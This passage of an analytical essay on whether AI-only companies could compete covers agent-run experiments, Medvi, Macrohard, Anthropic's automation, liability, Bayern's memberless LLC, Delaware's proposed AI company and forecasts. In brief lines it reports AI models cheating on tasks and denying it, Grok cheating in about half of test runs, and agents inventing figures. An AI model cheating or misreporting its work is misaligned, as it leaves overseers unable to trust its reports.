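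The agents also did nothing without an instruction or another trigger, and once they started, they were hard to stop. When Ratliff joked that a chat about their weekends sounded like a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning one and used up the $30 of credit he had bought. A Stanford student eventually helped by writing software that limited how many times each agent could speak in a meeting.

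After about three months, HurumoAI had a working prototype of Sloth Surf, a website that procrastinates on the user's behalf by browsing the internet and sending back a summary. The agents did much of the programming, but Ratliff decided when they worked and which of their reports to believe. At that point the company had no sales record to compare with a competitor's. The agents ran on models from 2025, and today's models would surely write better software. It's less clear that they would report their work more honestly, since leading models still sometimes cheat and deny it.

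### The one-person billion-dollar company

At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Dario Amodei predicted with 70–80% confidence that the first billion-dollar company with a single employee would appear in 2026. Such a company would show how few people a successful business needs, though it would not be an all-AI company.

The best-known candidate is Medvi, a telehealth company that sells weight-loss drugs online. Matthew Gallagher started it in Los Angeles in 2024 with about $20,000, and used AI tools to write its software, produce advertisements and answer customers. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that Medvi had sales of $401 million in 2025, made a profit of about 16%, and was on course for $1.8 billion in 2026. Gallagher's only employee at the time was his brother.

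This nearly fulfills Amodei's prediction, but two people worked there, and the $1.8 billion was a projection of annual sales. A "billion-dollar company" usually means one that investors value at a billion dollars, and a company that resells other firms' services can have very large sales but be worth much less.

Medvi also needs many more people than it employs. Other companies provide the doctors, pharmacies and shipping, and Medvi hires contractors for some of its own work. If, for illustration, its suppliers needed one worker for every $400,000 of Medvi's sales, about 1,000 people elsewhere would have been working for its customers in 2025. Sales per employee can be misleading because it leaves these workers out. As Coase's theory would predict, cheaper coordination has let Medvi buy work that a larger company might do itself. AI replaced some of the marketers, programmers and support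 staff Gallagher would otherwise have hired.

Unlike the agents' shops, Medvi has to compete for customers with larger companies such as Hims & Hers. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent it a warning letter over misleading claims about its drugs. Journalists also found AI-altered before-and-after pictures in its marketing and nonexistent doctors in advertisements for it. Some of its growth may have come from claims that a more careful company wouldn't make. A marketing department might have stopped some of these claims, which a founder who approves everything alone has less time to check.

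### Macrohard

In August 2025 Elon Musk announced a more ambitious plan than a one-person company. Macrohard, a project at the AI company xAI, would build a software company run purely by AI. The name is a joke about Microsoft. Musk reasoned that companies like Microsoft make no physical products, so AI should be able to simulate them entirely.

In March 2026 Musk described it as a joint project with Tesla, also called Digital Optimus. xAI's model Grok would direct a second, faster system that watches a computer screen and operates the keyboard and mouse. Musk said this could in principle do the work of entire companies. The product was still under development and had no trading record, so his description gave no evidence on whether such a firm can win customers. A company built on Grok would also have a reliability problem, since Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's test runs.

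### Automating the work inside Anthropic

Anthropic is the clearest case of a large, successful company handing over its own knowledge work to AI. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. The company also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision.

The share of work that Claude leads is the better measure of who is in charge, because a programmer who tells Claude what to build, rejects the first version and approves the second has made most of the decisions without writing any of the code. On that measure, people still led about three-quarters of the work. Claude's 26% depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models and excludes decisions about which products to sell, how much to charge or whom to hire.

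Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Google and others for the same customers, so it has passed a market test that none of the agent-run businesses has passed. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's model development suggests that automation is helping it compete. But Anthropic's sales have also grown because it sells AI, and a bank or an insurer that automated the same share of its work might gain much less. Its main rivals use AI heavily too, and all of these companies still have human managers, so competition between them doesn't test whether a company would do better without human managers.

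## Whether AI-only firms would take digital markets, and when

The fifth premise is that an AI-only firm's advantages let it grow at the expense of other companies. This is plausible if the other companies use no AI, but much harder to defend if they use both employees and agents, because they can rent the same models and already have customers, data and a reputation.

### Two kinds of competitor

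Suppose three companies do bookkeeping online for small businesses. The table gives invented figures for the monthly cost of serving one client.

| Monthly cost per client (invented) | Firm without AI | AI-using firm | New AI-only firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $150 | $15 | $0 |
| AI agents | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Software and other costs | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Winning and keeping clients | $10 | $10 | $40 |
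| Total | $180 | $65 | $80 |

The AI-only firm could charge $90, half of what the work costs the firm without AI, and still make $10 per client. But the AI-using firm could make the same profit by charging $75, because it pays $15 for staff but spends $30 less on winning and keeping clients, who already know it. The AI-only firm would have the lowest costs only if it could win and keep clients for less than $25 a month each.

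Agents have so far been bad at finding customers, as Andon Labs' online businesses showed. But reputation matters more in some markets than in others. It matters a lot in bookkeeping, where a client may not learn of a mistake until the tax office finds it, but much less for stock photos, which buyers can judge immediately.

An established company that finds its last employees a hindrance can also dismiss them. AI-only firms would then take the market, but they would be established companies rather than start-ups.

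The comparison also assumes that everyone can rent the same models. If an AI developer kept its best model for itself and used it to run its own bookkeeping company, the AI-using firm would have to compete using worse agents. The interviews with AI researchers mentioned earlier suggest this could happen. But the advantage would come from owning the model, and the developer would have it whether or not its bookkeeping company employed people.

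### Why established companies might be too slow

The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, imagines an insurer with no employees that settles claims in minutes and charges 50% less than its competitors. The price is the least believable part, because if claims use up 65% of an insurer's premiums, a competitor with no other costs could charge only 35% less, unless it attracted customers who claim less often. AI-only firms have more room to cut prices in businesses that sell mostly labor, such as translation or customer support.

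Starting such a firm can be cheap. Andon Labs' 15 online businesses lost an average of $183 each. At that rate, an investor could start 1,000 for $183,000 and come out ahead if one became worth more than that. But nobody knows whether even one in 1,000 would succeed, and if many investors tried this, they would bid up the price of the same advertising.

A new firm also has no staff, habits or old software to reorganize. In a 1990 article, the economic historian Paul David used factory electrification to explain why this matters. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

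Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from a central engine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-story buildings. Tearing down a working factory to make this change rarely made sense, so the new layout spread mainly as companies built new factories.

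Programming shows a similar pattern. At the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output, AI helped much more with newer code than with older code. Companies in general still used AI for only a small share of their work at the end of 2025. Etzioni's *The AI white collar displacement debate* describes an argument by economists at the trading firm Citadel Securities that businesses will not necessarily adopt AI at an accelerating pace just because AI can improve itself.

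Some large companies are moving faster. In June 2026, the chair of a state AI committee said Morgan Stanley was already giving agents access to its stock trading platforms, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware.

People who expect slow adoption point to AI's brittleness, its tendency to make things up, and the difficulty of changing how a company works (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A new AI-only firm avoids only the last of these. If agents invent figures, they will do it in a start-up as well as in a bank, and the start-up has no human staff to notice the errors. New firms therefore benefit most if agents become reliable before established companies have had time to reorganize.

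Entrants also need time to grow. A firm that starts with 0.01% of a market has to double its share about 12 times to reach 40%. Even if it doubles every six months, which is extremely fast for a company, that takes six years, so a firm founded in 2028 would reach 40% in 2034. An established company can do a lot of reorganizing in that time.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

Limited liability protects a company's owners, but a victim can usually still sue an employee who personally committed fraud or injured someone through negligence. An AI-only firm has no employees to sue. If an AI-only payroll service has $200,000 and makes a mistake that costs its clients $1 million, the clients may have to bear $800,000 of the loss. A large employer might reasonably pay more to use a payroll company with more assets at stake.

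Insurance could solve this problem, but AI-only firms may be hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if all 1,000 companies run on the same model and share its flaws, they could all fail together, and the insurer might face a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve and will charge higher premiums to cover that. An AI-using firm with the same model has the same problem, though its staff may catch some of the mistakes.

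Other businesses need people because licensing rules generally require a licensed person to sign an audit, represent a client in court or prescribe a drug. Signing takes seconds, but careful professionals will want to read what they sign because they could lose their license over it.

These are good reasons for a company to keep some people, but not many. Three licensed accountants with 10,000 agents might satisfy the law, the insurer and most clients. That company would be an AI-using firm, so the claim about AI-only firms would be false, but it would still need hundreds fewer bookkeepers.

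### What company law allows

An AI can't own a company or sit on its board in the main jurisdictions, because the law treats software as property, not as a legal person. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* requires every director of a corporation to be "a natural person". British law requires every company to have at least one human director.

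Some US states have gone further. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and in March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. An Ohio bill would also bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission.

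Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law nevertheless allows companies with no people in them. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of business whose owners are called members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a piece of software decides.
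3. The founder transfers the software and any hardware it needs to the company.
4. The founder leaves, so the company has no members.

The software controls a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue because the company is a legal person, even though the software is not. Laws that only deny personhood to AI would therefore not obviously stop this arrangement. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) repeats that the software doesn't even have to be intelligent.

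The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the fourth step. He argues that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC and that courts would not let it continue. He cites, for example, New York's definition of an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that definitions don't override a law's working provisions, and that New York's law describes situations in which an LLC can exist without members. New York sets a default time limit for finding a new member, but Virginia doesn't.

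Bayern also describes two ways around the objection. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could appoint 1,000 unconnected members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to always vote no. At most 980 could then vote yes, so nobody could overrule the software. Only one state would have to accept such a company, because states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was formed.

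An AI-only firm with a human owner doesn't need any of this, because the owner can stay on as the only member and let the software make the decisions. Bayern considers this arrangement fragile because the owner can change the rules or take the money at any time, but most investors would insist on those powers. A corporation could get a similar result with human directors who approve whatever the agents propose, though directors who never look at what they approve risk being sued. Company law therefore makes an AI-only firm awkward to run, but probably not impossible.

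### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware may make it less awkward for an AI agent to run a company. Government Technology reported that its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC today because of the "human touches" the rules require. In June 2026 a state committee proposed a new legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company, whose manager would be an AI agent. Several other states recognize businesses governed by blockchain software, but Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that Delaware's proposal is unusual in specifically allowing AI agents as managers.

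The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would allow AICs only in a supervised 30-month trial. Each AIC would have a single member, which during the trial would have to be an existing Delaware entity such as a corporation or LLC. One AIC could not own another, which would rule out Bayern's pair of companies that own each other. An AIC would have to hold a minimum amount of cash, and its owner would have to be able to shut the agent down.

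Courts would presume that the agent intended whatever it did and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. This would help victims, who might otherwise struggle to prove that software meant to deceive them. Applicants could ask for exemptions from licensing rules, but the agency in charge of each rule could refuse.

The owner would not normally be liable for the AIC's debts. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, list exceptions for owners who underfund the company or use it for fraud or willful lawbreaking. They argue that without the AIC, autonomous commerce will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have an interest in the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is secretary of state of Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from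 company taxes and fees.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the law professor Andrew Baker called the plan's liability shield for owners excessively generous. In October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation.

By mid-November nobody had introduced the bill, and legislators don't expect to consider it until 2027. If it passed in mid-2027 and the test started immediately, the test would end around the start of 2030. Until then, an AIC would find it hard to sell a three-year contract, because it would have to tell everyone it deals with that it is a test, that the state doesn't endorse it, and when the test will end.

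One state could still change the situation for the whole country. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's view that competition between states for company registrations makes it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate companies controlled by software. Davis is more optimistic and thinks governments could require companies to disclose their owners and directors and exclude any that aren't human.

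### Whether competition forces people out

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies will remove people even if few of those involved want this, because managers who resist eventually lose the market to competitors who don't. As AI gets better at business decisions, a company that keeps strict human oversight falls behind one that lets AI decide, and investors move their money to companies that can grow without hiring. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for AI. Meanwhile, companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people less useful and speeds up their replacement.

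A related model, in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), shows how companies could end up worse off by each doing what is best for itself. It assumes that laid-off workers don't find new jobs fast enough and so spend less. In an invented example, ten companies sell to one another's workers. Replacing a worker saves a company $20,000 a year, but the worker's lost spending costs the ten companies $30,000 in profit, or $3,000 each. The company that replaces the worker gains $17,000, and the other nine lose $27,000 between them. If all ten companies replace a worker, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000 in profit, leaving it $10,000 worse off.

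With 100 companies, each would bear only $300 of the loss it causes, so more competition makes the problem worse. Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation would solve it in their model, while a universal basic income or retraining would not. In the example, a tax of $27,000 per replaced worker would make each company pay for the loss it causes the others. But a digital service can easily move abroad, so a tax in one country might mostly help foreign competitors.

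Competition tends to remove human oversight that protects outsiders more than oversight that saves the company money. A supervisor who costs a company $100,000 a year and prevents $300,000 in refunds makes it more competitive. But if the supervisor prevents $300,000 in damage to people who can't make the company pay, a rival without a supervisor has lower costs. This is a good reason for liability rules, but it doesn't show that companies without any people would win.

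The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different objection, that people would still own the companies and collect the profits if AI did all the work, so power would become concentrated in a few owners instead of passing to AI. Competition also doesn't force anyone to let AI own things, because an owner can let agents make as much money as possible without supervising them and keep the proceeds. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that everyone loses power, but it accepts most of what Kulveit and colleagues expect inside companies, since a company run by unsupervised agents is an AI-only firm even if a person collects the profits.

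The essay also argues that governments can regulate companies, and that a gradual problem gives people time to react. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks it would be far harder to stop companies from using AI than to pause its development, because so many firms, countries and individuals are competing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted.

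### The few dates for AI-only firms

Few people have predicted when AI-only firms will emerge, and some of the closest predictions are about AI-using firms instead. In April 2025, Microsoft predicted that within five years every organization would start becoming a "frontier firm", in which agents do the work and people oversee them.

| Source | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Every organization starts to become a "frontier firm" | By 2030 |
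| Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs | AI can run a company like Walmart | Mid-2028 |
| Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs | AI can run health care | Mid-2031 |
| BCG Henderson Institute | AI-only firms become a reality | "Five years or 15", unknown |
| A fictional history written as if in 2041 | First corporations without human workers, mostly gimmicks | 2032 |
| The same fictional history | Most new companies are essentially AI-run | By 2041 |

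Petersson's dates are for what AI will be able to do, and he sells software for handing businesses over to agents. The fictional history is one possible future, not a forecast, but its order of events is plausible. Companies in it first automate tasks, then whole workflows, and then management. Over the mid and late 2030s, many slow adopters go out of business because they can't match their competitors' prices. The biggest companies often start the new firms because they have the most data on what works. In 2041 nearly every country still requires a human board, although many board members let AI do most of their work.

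### From capable AI to a market leader

Forecasts of capable AI are much more common than forecasts of AI-only firms leading a market, which here means having the largest share of a sizable digital market, such as online bookkeeping. If capable AI has a 50% chance of arriving by some year, the chance that AI-only firms will lead a market by then is much lower. The probabilities below are invented. Each one assumes that the steps above it have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance that every step happens.

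| Step (invented probabilities) | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do remote work to employers' standards | 50% | 80% |
| They cost less than people, including supervision | 90% | 95% |
| Adding people no longer improves the result enough to pay for them | 60% | 80% |
| AI-only firms are better organized than AI-using firms | 50% | 60% |
| An AI-only firm leads a digital market by that year | 30% | 60% |
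| **All five** | **4%** | **22%** |

The last step is unlikely by 2030 because capable agents might not arrive until 2029, which would leave a new firm only a year to grow. A more confident forecaster who gives each of the last four steps a 90% chance would get 33% by 2030. Someone who agrees with the AI Futures Project's most optimistic forecaster about TED-AI would start above 50%. The chance is higher for a small market, such as stock photos, and much lower for most digital markets at once.

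A deliberate slowdown would change the forecast for later years a lot. If governments delayed capable agents by five years, the chance of having them by 2035 would fall from 80% to 50%. The chance of an AI-only market leader by 2035 would then fall from 22% to 4% if everything else also took five years longer, but only to 14% if the other steps kept their 2035 probabilities.

The true figure would probably be in between. Legislators could use the delay to settle the rules for AI-only firms, which would help those firms. But established companies could use it to reorganize around the agents they already had, which would take away much of a newcomer's advantage. If that lowered the chance of the last step from 60% to 40%, the total would be about 9%. If the chance of such a slowdown is 30% and the other numbers hold, the overall chance by 2035 is about 18%.
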